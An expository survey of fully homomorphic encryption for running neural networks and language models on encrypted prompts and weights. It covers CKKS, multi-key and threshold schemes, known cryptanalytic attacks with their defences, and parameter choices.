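# Fully homomorphic encryption for neural network inference and how far it scales

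## Computing on encrypted data: the background

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any computation on encrypted data. The result is also encrypted and can be decrypted only with the secret key. A hospital could send encrypted scans to a company's server, which could run a diagnostic program on them, and only the hospital could read the diagnosis. The first construction dates from 2009. Researchers have since applied FHE to neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots.

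Suppose a developer has promised a country or other beneficiary the use of an AI model. The developer will not hand over the weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training produced, because anyone who holds them can copy the model. The beneficiary will not reveal its prompts. Could the model run with both the weights and the prompts encrypted, so that no party ever holds either in readable form?

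Inference means running a trained model, and "private inference" can mean two things. In encrypted-input inference, the server holds readable weights and computes on an encrypted prompt. In encrypted-weight inference, the weights are encrypted as well, so the machine running the model cannot read them. Nearly all published systems use encrypted-input inference, which protects the beneficiary's prompts but still requires a machine that the developer trusts with the weights. If the machine is in the beneficiary's country, or anywhere else outside the developer's control, only encrypted-weight inference protects the weights.

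*Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) lists three ways to keep prompts private without FHE. Users can run the model on their own computers, which requires the developer to give them the weights. They can rely on secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor designed to keep the machine's owner from seeing the data inside, but privacy then depends on the hardware maker having built them correctly. Or several parties can compute jointly, each holding a piece of the data, which requires heavy communication between them. FHE needs no trusted hardware and no communication during the computation, but it takes a lot of computation.

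### Encryption that permits arithmetic

Ordinary encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into encrypted data (ciphertext), which nobody can do anything useful with until it is decrypted. An FHE scheme has the standard three algorithms, for generating keys, encrypting and decrypting, and adds a fourth, usually called Eval. Eval takes a program and ciphertexts of its inputs, and uses only public keys to produce a ciphertext of the program's output.

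*Lecture 15* (Kalai, 2025), from a set of MIT course notes, gives three conditions for such a scheme. First, decrypting the output of Eval must give the right answer. Second, the encryption must be secure in the standard sense, meaning that an attacker who sees an encryption of one of two known messages cannot tell which one was encrypted. Third, the output ciphertext must not grow with the size of the program. Without the third condition, the server could trivially return the encrypted inputs together with the program, and the user could decrypt the inputs and run the program. In neural network inference the program is the model, so this would give the user the weights that the developer wants to protect.

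Any computation on bits breaks down into AND, OR and NOT, which can be written as arithmetic: x AND y is xy, NOT x is 1 − x, and x OR y is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Eval can therefore run any program if the scheme can add and multiply encrypted numbers any number of times.

Craig Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, describes a scheme simple enough to try with small numbers. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, pick a small random number that is even for 0 and odd for 1, and add a random multiple of 101 to it. The small number is the noise. To decrypt, find the distance from the ciphertext to the nearest multiple of 101 and check whether it is even or odd. Addition and multiplication of bits (modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0) are then just addition and multiplication of the ciphertexts. Here are three encryptions of the bit 1, with noise 5, 7 and 3, and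 what happens when they meet:

| Step | Ciphertext | Noise | Decrypts to | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit, 5 + 37 × 101 | 3,742 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second bit, 7 + 52 × 101 | 5,259 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Third bit, 3 + 20 × 101 | 2,023 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| First plus second | 9,001 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| First times second | 19,679,178 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| That product times the third | 39,810,977,094 | 105, which looks like 4 | 0 | 1 |

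Adding the ciphertexts added their noise (5 + 7 = 12), and multiplying them multiplied it (5 × 7 = 35). The second multiplication raised the noise to 105, more than half the key, so the nearest multiple of 101 was no longer the right one and decryption failed. A larger key allows more multiplications before decryption fails. In Gentry's example settings, the fresh noise has N bits and the key has N² bits, so only about N fresh ciphertexts can be multiplied together.

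The same toy example shows why encrypted weights are harder to compute with than readable ones. Multiplying the first ciphertext by a readable 3 gives 11,226, with noise 15. Multiplying it by an encrypted number also brings in that number's noise and doubles the ciphertext's length. Gentry points out that the user can encrypt a description of the function along with the data, so encrypted-weight inference is possible in principle. But the weights and the prompt must then be encrypted under compatible keys, and someone must hold the key that decrypts the answer.

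Bootstrapping gets around the noise limit by running the decryption procedure under encryption, which restores a used-up ciphertext. It also takes more computation than any other FHE operation.

### The problem that keeps the data secret

Modern schemes take their security from a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Take two secret numbers, 3 and 5, and do all arithmetic modulo 17, keeping only remainders after division by 17. Two equations about the secret would be

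- 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves 7
- 11 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 53, which leaves 2

Anyone who sees the coefficients and the right-hand sides can find the secret with school algebra. But if small errors are added to the right-hand sides, so that 8 and 1 are published instead of 7 and 2, the same algebra gives 9 and 1, which is far from the secret, 3 and 5. With two unknowns, an attacker can still try every possibility. With many hundreds of unknowns and a suitable modulus, nobody knows an efficient way to find the secret, or even to tell the altered right-hand sides from random numbers.

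A right-hand side with a small error added can hide a bit. Encrypting a 1 means adding 8, which is about half of 17, to the first right-hand side, which gives 8 + 8 = 16. The holder of the secret computes the true value, 7, and subtracts it, leaving 9. This is close to 8, so the bit was 1. A remainder close to 0 would have meant 0. To everyone else, the encrypted number looks random. The error that protects the secret is also the noise that grows during computation.

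How fast the error grows depends on the scheme. Kalai works through a 2013 construction by Gentry, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters in which each addition about doubles the error and each multiplication enlarges it by a factor of about n log q, where n is the number of unknowns and q the modulus. A computation d steps deep then needs q to be much larger than (n log q)^d times the initial error. Each extra step of depth requires a larger q, which makes every ciphertext larger, so people who design encrypted neural networks keep close track of how many multiplications happen in sequence.

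Plain LWE takes a lot of memory because each equation needs its own list of coefficients. The practical schemes for arithmetic use a variant, Ring-LWE, that packs the coefficients into polynomials. The degree of the ring, written N or n, is the number of coefficients in each polynomial. The ring's algebraic structure saves a great deal of memory and time, but an attacker may also be able to exploit it.

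That worry became more concrete on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by an internal version of its Claude model, that solves certain Ring-LWE problems. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the running time is about n^O(log n), so security rises much more slowly with the degree than cryptographers had believed. The attack poses no immediate danger, since it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, standards for encryption and signatures that use related structures. The group reports no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers or in quantum attacks on unstructured LWE.

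This reassurance may not apply to FHE. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standards use rings of degree 256, 512 or 1,024, much smaller than the attack requires. FHE rings are far larger, commonly of degree 65,536, and designers enlarge them to make more room for multiplication. The new attack improves relative to older ones as the ring grows. Whether 65,536 is large enough to matter depends on constants that the n^O(log n) formula omits, and the group's estimate of the resources the attack needs covers the two standards, not FHE. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which does not exist yet.

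*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives an attack that runs on ordinary computers but would outperform existing attacks only at astronomically large problem sizes. ChatGPT wrote this exposition under Smart's prompting.

None of this is a reason to distrust FHE for a prompt that only needs to stay secret for a year or two. Encrypted weights are a harder case because whoever stores the ciphertexts can keep them and wait for better attacks. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), the results lower Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices.

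### From the first proposal to CKKS

Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed computing on encrypted data in 1978 but could not find a secure scheme. Basic RSA allows multiplication of encrypted numbers, and a few later systems allowed addition, but for three decades no scheme allowed unlimited use of both. Gentry's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* presented one in 2009. It showed that if a scheme can evaluate a slightly extended version of its own decryption procedure, bootstrapping lets it evaluate computations of any length. Zvika Brakerski and Vinod Vaikuntanathan based FHE directly on LWE in 2011. In 2017 Jung Hee Cheon, Andrey Kim, Miran Kim and Yongsoo Song published CKKS, the scheme that most encrypted language-model systems use.

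CKKS does approximate arithmetic on real numbers. It stores each number as a whole number with an agreed scale, much as a shop stores prices in cents. With a scale of 1,000, 1.234 becomes 1,234 and 2.5 becomes 2,500. Multiplying these whole numbers gives 3,085,000, at a scale of a million. Dividing by 1,000 and rounding gives 3,085, or 3.085 at the original scale. In CKKS, that division also shrinks the ciphertext's modulus, which can happen only a limited number of times. Each remaining reduction is called a level. A multiplication uses at least one level, and when none are left, the ciphertext needs bootstrapping. The small rounding errors mix with the encryption noise, and CKKS treats both as ordinary numerical imprecision.

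One CKKS ciphertext holds thousands of numbers, each in its own slot. A ring of degree 65,536 gives 32,768 slots. Adding or multiplying two ciphertexts adds or multiplies all the slots at once, first with first, second with second and so on. The only way to combine numbers in different slots is a rotation, which shifts the whole row. Take a four-slot ciphertext holding (1, 2, 3, 4) and the readable weights (2, 0, 1, 3). To compute the sum of their products:

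1. Multiply slot by slot: (2, 0, 3, 12).
2. Rotate by two places, giving (3, 12, 2, 0), and add: (5, 12, 5, 12).
3. Rotate by one place, giving (12, 5, 12, 5), and add: (17, 17, 17, 17).

Computing the answer, 17, used one level and two rotations. Packing, the choice of which number goes into which slot, determines how many rotations a large matrix needs.

The server cannot do all this with the ciphertexts alone. When it multiplies two ciphertexts, decrypting the product requires the square of the secret key instead of the key itself, and a rotation causes a similar mismatch. Evaluation keys let the server convert the result back to the original key without being able to decrypt it. They are large public keys that contain encrypted versions of the secret key. *Homomorphic encryption schemes based on coding theory and polynomials* (2025) notes that publishing a key encrypted under itself requires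 another assumption, circular security. The conversion is also slow, which is why Lim and colleagues rank rotations and multiplications of two ciphertexts as the most computationally demanding operations after bootstrapping. Multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number needs no conversion. Most of the server's work is of this kind when only the input is encrypted, but if the weights are encrypted too, these multiplications also need the conversion.

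Unlike CKKS, BGV and BFV are exact. They compute with whole numbers modulo some t, so a result of t or more wraps around. With t = 100, for example, 130 becomes 30. Exactness suits counting and database queries, for which *Zeppelin* (2026) notes that an approximate answer may be unacceptable. TFHE works on single bits or short integers. Its bootstrapping can apply a lookup table while it removes noise, which makes it easy to compute comparisons and other functions that are otherwise difficult. CKKS is a better fit for language models because they consist mostly of large matrices of real numbers and tolerate small errors.

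### What a transformer computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which repeat the same kind of layer many times. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table of weights turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Lim and colleagues write that existing systems leave this lookup to the user's device, before encryption. This is fine when only the prompt needs protection, but it requires giving the user the table, which is part of the model, so a developer who wants to hide every weight cannot use this approach.

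Each layer then does two things. The first is attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens around it. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key (unrelated to encryption keys) and a value. The model multiplies each query with every key to get a score for how relevant one token is to another. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's output is the sum of the values, each weighted by its share. In symbols, attention is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values and d is the number of entries in a key vector. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, and another weight matrix mixes the results.

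The other half of the layer is a feed-forward network, which multiplies by a weight matrix, applies an activation function to each number separately, and multiplies by a second weight matrix. The activation function lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. A common choice is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. For each half, the layer also adds the input back to the output and normalizes vectors by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range.

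After the last layer, multiplying by one more matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the system picks the next token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random using those probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

| Part of the model | Additions and multiplications only? | What meets what under encrypted-input inference |
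|---|---|---|
| Weight matrices | Yes | Ciphertext with readable weights |
| Attention scores and weighted sums | Yes | Ciphertext with ciphertext |
| Adding the input back | Yes | Ciphertext with ciphertext (addition) |
| Softmax | No: exponentials and division | |
| Normalization | Partly: the square root and the division are not | |
| Activation function | No | |
| Next-token choice | No: comparisons or a random draw | |

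If the weights are encrypted, the first row, by far the largest in a big model, changes to ciphertext with ciphertext. The "no" rows are difficult whether or not the weights are encrypted. CKKS has no exponential, division or comparison, so designers replace these functions with polynomials, which consist of additions and multiplications. A more accurate polynomial usually needs more multiplications in sequence, and so more levels and more bootstrapping.

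Encryption also prevents the server from skipping unnecessary work. Gentry points out that the server has to process every encrypted input, since skipping half of them would reveal that they did not matter. A user willing to disclose that the relevant files lie in a certain 1% of the data can cut the work by a factor of 100. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which save computation by sending each token through only a few of their sub-networks. When the token is encrypted, the server cannot see which sub-networks are chosen, so it must run them all unless somebody reveals the choice.

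Math ∩ Programming's *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026) describes a test of HEIR, Google's tool for turning ordinary programs into encrypted ones. A three-layer network that detects credit-card fraud took about 2 seconds on encrypted input, using one processor thread, against half a millisecond on readable input. That is a slowdown of about 4,000 times for a network small enough to fit its input in a single ciphertext and avoid bootstrapping. For language models, *SoK*, a survey by Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) of 20 CKKS-based systems with up to 8 billion parameters (weights), puts the slowdown at roughly 10,000 times. Both figures are for protecting the input, since the fraud detector's weights were readable throughout and the survey's systems are built to hide the prompt.

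## Deciding what is encrypted and who can decrypt it

Whoever holds the secret key can read anything encrypted under it, and in encrypted-input inference the user holds it. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a client that goes offline after sending its prompt, while the server generates the whole answer under encryption. *Cerium* (2025), a framework for running encrypted models on several graphics processors, divides the roles the same way and treats model stealing as out of scope. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference in Practice* (Andreoletti, Rudi and colleagues, 2026) defines privacy as only the client being able to read the prompt and the answer, a definition that does not cover the model's weights.

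Encrypting the weights usually involves a third party. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes a setting in which a model owner decides whether to share the weights with the server. If the owner refuses, the server gets only ciphertexts. For a promised model, the owner is the developer and the user is the beneficiary. The host, whose machine runs the model, could be the developer, the beneficiary or another company. The developer trained the model and can always read the weights, so the table lists only who else can.

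| What is encrypted, and under which key | Who else can read the weights | Who can read the prompts | Who can read the answers | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only, under the beneficiary's key | Host | Beneficiary | Beneficiary | Host |
| Weights only, under the developer's key | Nobody | Beneficiary and host | Developer and beneficiary | Host or developer |
| Both, under one key that the beneficiary holds | Beneficiary | Beneficiary | Beneficiary | Host |
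| Both, under one key that the developer holds | Nobody | Beneficiary and developer | Developer and beneficiary | Host or developer |
| Both, under separate keys | Nobody | Beneficiary | Beneficiary, with the developer's help | Host or developer |
| Both, under a key shared among several holders | Any group of holders large enough to decrypt | Beneficiary, and any such group | Beneficiary, and any such group | Host, or enough holders refusing together |

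Using one key for everything fails because whoever holds it can decrypt any ciphertext they obtain, whether it contains weights or an answer. A beneficiary who holds the key to read its answers can therefore also decrypt the weights once it obtains their ciphertexts, and if it is also the host, it has them from the start. Giving the key to the developer instead protects the weights but exposes every prompt and answer. A trusted third party could hold the key, but it could then read everything.

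The company Belfort runs an 8-billion-parameter model on encrypted prompts, but all users of its research preview share the same secret key, and Belfort has published the seed that generates it. As Belfort's *Current limitations* explains, this lets anybody who gets hold of a ciphertext from the preview read its contents, and users should submit only test data.

Encrypting only the weights might suit a beneficiary that runs the model on its own machine. Its prompts stay on that machine, but the developer has to decrypt each answer and would see it. The beneficiary can prevent this by adding a secret random number to every slot of the encrypted answer and subtracting the numbers after decryption. The developer then sees only random-looking numbers and cannot tell whether they hide an answer or something else. Encrypting only the weights also saves little computation, because all intermediate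 results are encrypted after the first multiplication by the weights.

### Separate keys for the weights and the prompts

Multi-key FHE allows computation on ciphertexts that belong to different keys. Chen, Dai and colleagues, in *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts*, built a version for CKKS and tested it on a neural network whose weights and input were under different keys. Applied to a developer and a beneficiary, it works as follows:

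1. **Key generation.** Each party generates its own secret key, with matching public and evaluation keys. Both start from the same public random numbers, but neither secret key leaves its owner.
2. **Encryption.** The developer encrypts the weights once under its key. The beneficiary encrypts each prompt under its own.
3. **Evaluation.** The host runs the model. As soon as it combines a weight with a prompt, the result needs both keys.
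4. **Partial decryption.** The developer applies its secret key to its part of the encrypted answer, adds noise and sends the result to the beneficiary.
5. **Combination.** The beneficiary applies its own key to the remaining part and adds everything up.

An ordinary CKKS ciphertext has two parts, c₀ and c₁, and decrypts as c₀ + c₁s, where s is the secret key. A ciphertext under two keys has three parts and decrypts as c₀ + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂. Suppose the developer's key is 7, the beneficiary's is 12, all arithmetic is modulo 1,000, and the encrypted answer is (483, 311, 145). The developer computes 311 × 7 = 2,177, which reduces to 177, and adds noise of 2 to get 179. The beneficiary computes 145 × 12 = 1,740, which reduces to 740. The sum 483 + 179 + 740 reduces to 402, which is 4.02 if the scale is 100, compared with the exact answer of 4.00. Without the noise, the beneficiary could divide 177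 by 311 modulo 1,000 to get the developer's key.

Multiplication is difficult because the product of two such ciphertexts includes terms that need s₁s₂ for decryption, which neither party can compute alone. Chen and colleagues' solution lets the host remove these terms by combining one party's evaluation key with the other's public key. Multiplication takes longer as more parties join. In their tests on one thread of a laptop, with a ring of degree 32,768, a CKKS multiplication took 0.47 seconds with one key, 1.4 seconds with two, 4.3 with four and 15.2 with eight. Rotation time grew more slowly, from 0.17 seconds with one key to 0.36 with two and 1.4 with eight.

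Their neural network, with one convolutional and two fully connected layers, classified an image of a handwritten digit in about 1.8 seconds. Its weights were encrypted, but it is tiny compared with a language model. A developer with many beneficiaries can serve them all from one encrypted copy of the weights, because the work each computation takes depends only on the parties involved in it. The host still needs a set of evaluation keys for each party, and Belfort's single-key service already needs about 45 GB of them per secret key.

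### A shared key that nobody holds whole

Threshold FHE encrypts the weights and the prompts under one public key and splits the matching secret key among several holders. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system in which several organisations jointly fine-tune a model under encryption, uses a threshold version of CKKS. Each participant picks a secret share and publishes a piece derived from it. The published pieces are combined into one public key and one set of evaluation keys. In the simplest case, the secret key is the sum of the shares, which are never added together.

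Evaluation then works as it does with an ordinary key, so adding holders does not slow it down. To decrypt, each holder applies its share to the ciphertext and adds noise, and the sum of these partial decryptions gives the plaintext. The holders can also use a key switch to convert the encrypted answer into a ciphertext under the beneficiary's own public key, so they help with decryption without seeing the answer.

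If the key is a plain sum of shares, every holder must take part in decryption. To let a smaller group decrypt, most schemes use Shamir's secret sharing. For example, suppose the key is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to decrypt. The key is hidden in the line 5 + 3x, and the holders receive its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Two values determine the line, and therefore the key, while one value is consistent with any key. The holders can decrypt without revealing their values to each other. For a ciphertext part c, the first holder returns 8c and the second returns 11c, each with some noise. Anyone can then compute 2 × 8c − 11c = 5c, the same result the whole key would give.

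This kind of decryption is fast. *Tulva* (Cini, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme in which the holders can respond at different times without coordinating. With 512 holders, any 16 of whom can decrypt, each partial decryption takes 3.7 milliseconds and combining them takes 0.5 milliseconds, after half a second of preparation that needs no secrets.

*Tulva* has two shortcomings for joint control of a language model. First, a trusted dealer generates the secret key and hands out the shares, and Cini and colleagues leave a protocol without a dealer to future work. If the developer were the dealer, it could read every prompt, though the weights would be no less safe because it already has them. Second, the scheme does not directly support CKKS, because CKKS produces approximate results that violate the scheme's condition for correct decryption. *HE-OFT* avoids a dealer and uses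 CKKS, but its implementation requires everyone who holds a key share to take part in each decryption.

The choice between separate keys and a shared key depends on whom the parties trust. With separate keys, only the developer's key can decrypt the weights and only the beneficiary's key can decrypt the prompts. With a shared key, any large enough group of parties can decrypt both.

### Submitting the weights as an answer

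Under either scheme, the key holders help to decrypt ciphertexts whose contents they are not supposed to see. Sperling and Kulkarni (2025), in *SONNI*, point out that this allows what they call the Silver Platter attack. In their version a dishonest host colludes with the user. A beneficiary that runs its own machine could do it alone:

1. Take a stored ciphertext that contains 32,768 of the weights.
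2. Add a fresh encryption of zero. The contents stay the same, but the ciphertext no longer matches any that the developer has on file.
3. Submit the result as the encrypted answer to a prompt.
4. Receive the partial decryption from the developer, or from enough holders of a shared key.
5. Finish the decryption and read the weights.

Stealing a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 244,000 such requests at one weight per slot, which a busy service could handle in a day. The attacker doesn't break any encryption, and each request looks like normal use to the developer. This is a far more direct theft than training an imitation on the model's answers, which is possible under any arrangement that gives users answers.

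The developer cannot inspect each result before releasing it, because the answers are private. In Sperling and Kulkarni's defence, the developer puts secret test values into some of the slots alongside the user's data, shuffles the slots, and has the host compute a decoy function of the same form as the real one on the test values. The developer completes the decryption only if the test results are correct. With 32 of 1,024 slots reserved for tests, an attacker who extracts 10 weights at once has a 72% chance of escaping detection, and one who extracts 128 has a 1.1% chance. But the protocol does not support functions that rotate ciphertexts, and the usual ways of multiplying by large matrices depend on rotations, so it would need a redesign before it could protect a transformer.

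### Proving that an answer is genuine

A more general defence would be a proof that the submitted ciphertext came from running the agreed model on a prompt. FHE alone does not provide this proof, and Belfort acknowledges that its server could run a different model and return a validly encrypted result. Without such a proof, the user risks getting a wrong answer when only the prompt is encrypted, and the developer risks losing the model when the weights are encrypted.

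In verifiable FHE, the host attaches a short proof that it ran the computation correctly, and the key holders check the proof before they help with decryption. Such proofs, known as SNARKs, are already practical for many ordinary computations. They are hard to combine with FHE because they work best on arithmetic in large finite fields, whereas FHE computes with huge polynomials and repeatedly rounds them to control the noise.

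Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) report the most advanced results for CKKS in *Batch, Pack, and Prove*. They tested three small networks, each with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs. The networks needed between 48 and 192 ciphertext multiplications. The most computationally demanding part of the proof, which shows that the host rounded correctly, took between 1 minute 24 seconds and 5 minutes 54 seconds on one processor thread. They estimate that their previous method would have needed at least 1 hour 20 minutes for the largest network, using up to 48 threads. One component of the proof alone is about 160 MiB.

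These networks process 4,096 inputs at once, so the time per input is tiny, but they are only two multiplications deep and need no bootstrapping. In Kanpak and Unat's system, a single token from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, requires 1,072 bootstraps, each with many multiplications and rotations. Proofs for a language model are therefore still far from practical, even at the new speed.

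Cascudo and colleagues leave to future work the case where the server can read its model but keeps it secret, so the proof must not reveal the weights. This may matter less if the weights are encrypted, because the proof could refer openly to the weight ciphertexts, which are safe to show. But the proof would also have to show that the prompt is a fresh encryption by someone who knows its contents. Otherwise, an attacker could assemble a "prompt" from weight ciphertexts and learn something about the weights from the answer.

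Until proofs become practical, the developer could rerun a random 1% of requests and compare the results before helping to decrypt them. Evaluation uses no secrets, so anyone with the encrypted prompt, the encrypted weights and the evaluation keys can repeat it. An attacker would get about 100 stolen ciphertexts decrypted, on average, before being caught. Those would contain about 3 million weights, or 0.04% of an 8-billion-parameter model. The check would add 1% to the total computation, instead of doubling it as rerunning every request would, but the developer would need a machine that can run the encrypted model.

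### What decrypted answers reveal about the key

In CKKS, even a genuine decrypted result can reveal the secret key. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) showed that anyone who sees a ciphertext and its decrypted value can compute the key, often within seconds.

The two-equation example from the background section shows how. Small errors hid the secret by changing the right-hand sides from 7 and 2 to 8 and 1. Suppose both equations are encryptions of zero. An exact scheme removes the errors during decryption and returns 0 both times. CKKS leaves them in the result as tolerable imprecision and returns 1 and −1. The attacker subtracts these from the published 8 and 1 to recover 7 and 2, then solves the equations for the secret. Real CKKS has more unknowns, but because of its ring structure, a single ciphertext can be enough.

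Li and Micciancio recovered keys from all the main open-source libraries that implemented CKKS at the time, after computations such as variances and logistic functions. The scheme's original security proof covers only attackers who never see decrypted results, so the attack does not contradict it.

This is usually no problem for encrypted-input inference, because the client already holds the key and, as Kanpak and Unat note, the client returns no decrypted results to the server. It is a problem under joint control, because the beneficiary sees both the encrypted answer and the decrypted one. With separate keys, the beneficiary knows c₀, c₁, c₂, its own key and the result, so it can calculate c₁s₁ and solve for the developer's key, which decrypts all the weights. The developer must therefore add noise to its partial decryption, and that noise must be much larger than the 2 in the example.

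Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, calculated how much noise must be added to the answer. A conventional 128-bit security level requires about 75 bits of noise, or about 45 bits if a 64-bit level is accepted for the purely statistical part of the protection. They also proved that substantially less noise is insecure, and that the noise must match the worst error a computation could produce, because noise fitted to the actual error in each ciphertext leaks information. Forty-five bits is about 14 decimal digits of precision, which the answer loses unless the designers use a larger modulus to leave room for the noise in the ciphertext.

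The noise also has to increase with the number of answers decrypted. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) compares an analysis in which the noise grows in proportion to that number with a tighter one in which it grows with the square root. For a million answers, the first adds about 20 bits and the second about 10. Threshold schemes need still more noise, because each partial decryption must also hide the holder's key share. According to *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024), the amount of noise that hides a share is also enough to stop Li and Micciancio's attack.

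All these amounts are based on the assumption that the host runs the expected computation. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) reports that researchers bypassed the added-noise defence when the computation performed was not the one the parameters had been chosen for. A dishonest host could deliberately run a different computation, so what the host computed still needs to be checked even when noise is added.

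The host may not even need to see decrypted values to recover the secret key. Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, recovered complete keys by watching whether a client accepted or rejected the results it received. Software often discards an implausibly large output and requests it again. They constructed ciphertexts that decrypt to an acceptable value only if a guess about one coefficient of the key is right, and disguised each one with a fresh encryption of zero. For a ring of degree 65,536, they needed about 109,000 reactions, or about 1,800 when most of the key's coefficients were zero. Key holders who refused requests because the decrypted values looked wrong would give the same kind of signal. Checking a proof before decryption avoids this, because the decision to accept or reject then does not depend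 on the secret key.

### The power to refuse

Even if all these defences work, FHE protects the weights only from the moment someone encrypts them, and by then the developer has already held them in readable form. The developer can promise to delete its copy, but FHE gives nobody a way to verify the deletion. Training the model under encryption from the start would avoid the problem, but *Engineering Secure AI Systems with Lattice-Based Cryptography and Large Language Models* (Trivedi, 2026), a review of lattice-based cryptography for language models, classes even lightweight encrypted fine-tuning at production scale as a conjecture without experimental support. In practice, then, the aim that no party ever holds the readable weights has to be relaxed to exempt the developer.

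The second limit, which matters more to the beneficiary, is that anyone whose partial decryption is required can end the service by withholding it. With separate keys, the developer can block every answer this way, even if the beneficiary owns the hardware and keeps the encrypted weights. The developer cannot give up this power by supplying partial decryptions in advance, because each one depends on the ciphertext being decrypted. If the developer loses or destroys its key, the encrypted weights become useless.

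A shared key can spread this power, but at a price. If t of K holders can decrypt, any t of them can also extract the weights, and any K − t + 1 can stop the service. With five holders:

| Holders needed to decrypt | Smallest group that can read the weights | Smallest group that can stop the service |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

No threshold t protects both sides fully. The developer wants a high threshold, so that its weights stay secret even if some holders are dishonest, and the beneficiary wants a low one, so that a few refusals cannot cut it off. Three of five might be acceptable if the holders are the developer, the beneficiary and three institutions that neither controls. The promised access would then depend on those institutions, since the cryptography would enforce only how many holders must agree. The institutions would also need a way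 to check each ciphertext, because a quorum that approves everything automatically can decrypt the weights by mistake.

### Obfuscation and functional encryption

Program obfuscation, which hides a program's inner workings while still letting anyone run it, could in principle remove the need for key holders. The developer would write a small program that contains the secret key, checks the proof attached to a ciphertext, and decrypts only genuine answers. Once the beneficiary had an obfuscated copy, nobody could refuse a decryption. The developer could therefore no longer withdraw access if the beneficiary misused the model, and would still have held the readable weights.

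Cryptographers have known since 2001 that ideal obfuscation, which reveals nothing about a program except its outputs, is impossible for some programs. A weaker form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees only that if two equally long programs always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. In 2020 researchers showed how to build it from well-studied assumptions. Their construction is theoretical and far less efficient than FHE, and even the small program described above would have to verify a proof and decrypt polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients.

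Functional encryption takes another route. Its keys each reveal the result of one function of the encrypted data and nothing else, and the result comes out readable, so no separate decryption is necessary. Practical schemes can compute inner products, the sums of products that make up a matrix multiplication. Trivedi examined their use for transformers, with keys made from the rows of weight matrices, and found serious problems:

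- Each result is a readable equation about the hidden data. Someone with enough keys can solve the equations and recover the model's internal state exactly, just as knowing 2x + y and x + 3y reveals both x and y.
- Attention multiplies encrypted values by each other, which inner-product schemes cannot do.
- The keys for one attention layer take up 4 TiB under the parameters that the security proof requires. Trivedi describes a way to make them about a thousand times smaller, at some cost in security.

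Ordinary inner-product keys include the vector they apply to, so keys made from the weights would reveal the weights to whoever runs the model. A scheme that protected both the model and the prompt would need a single key for the function "run this encrypted model on this encrypted prompt". The developer could hand over that key once and could not revoke it. But functional encryption this general can be used to build program obfuscation, so it is at least as hard to construct as obfuscation.

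## Setting the encryption parameters and scheduling bootstrapping

The designers of an encrypted model must choose the sizes of the ring and the modulus. A larger modulus allows more multiplications between bootstraps but makes the encryption easier to break. A larger ring makes the encryption harder to break, but computation then takes more memory and time.

Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, in *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, calculated the largest modulus that each ring allows. At 128-bit security, the best known attack needs at least 2^128 operations.

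| Ring degree | Slots | Largest modulus at 128-bit security | At 192-bit | At 256-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 16,384 | 868 bits | 597 bits | 462 bits |
| 65,536 | 32,768 | 1,747 bits | 1,199 bits | 929 bits |
| 131,072 | 65,536 | 3,523 bits | 2,411 bits | 1,866 bits |

These limits also count the auxiliary part of the modulus, which the server needs when it uses evaluation keys to convert a result back to the original key.

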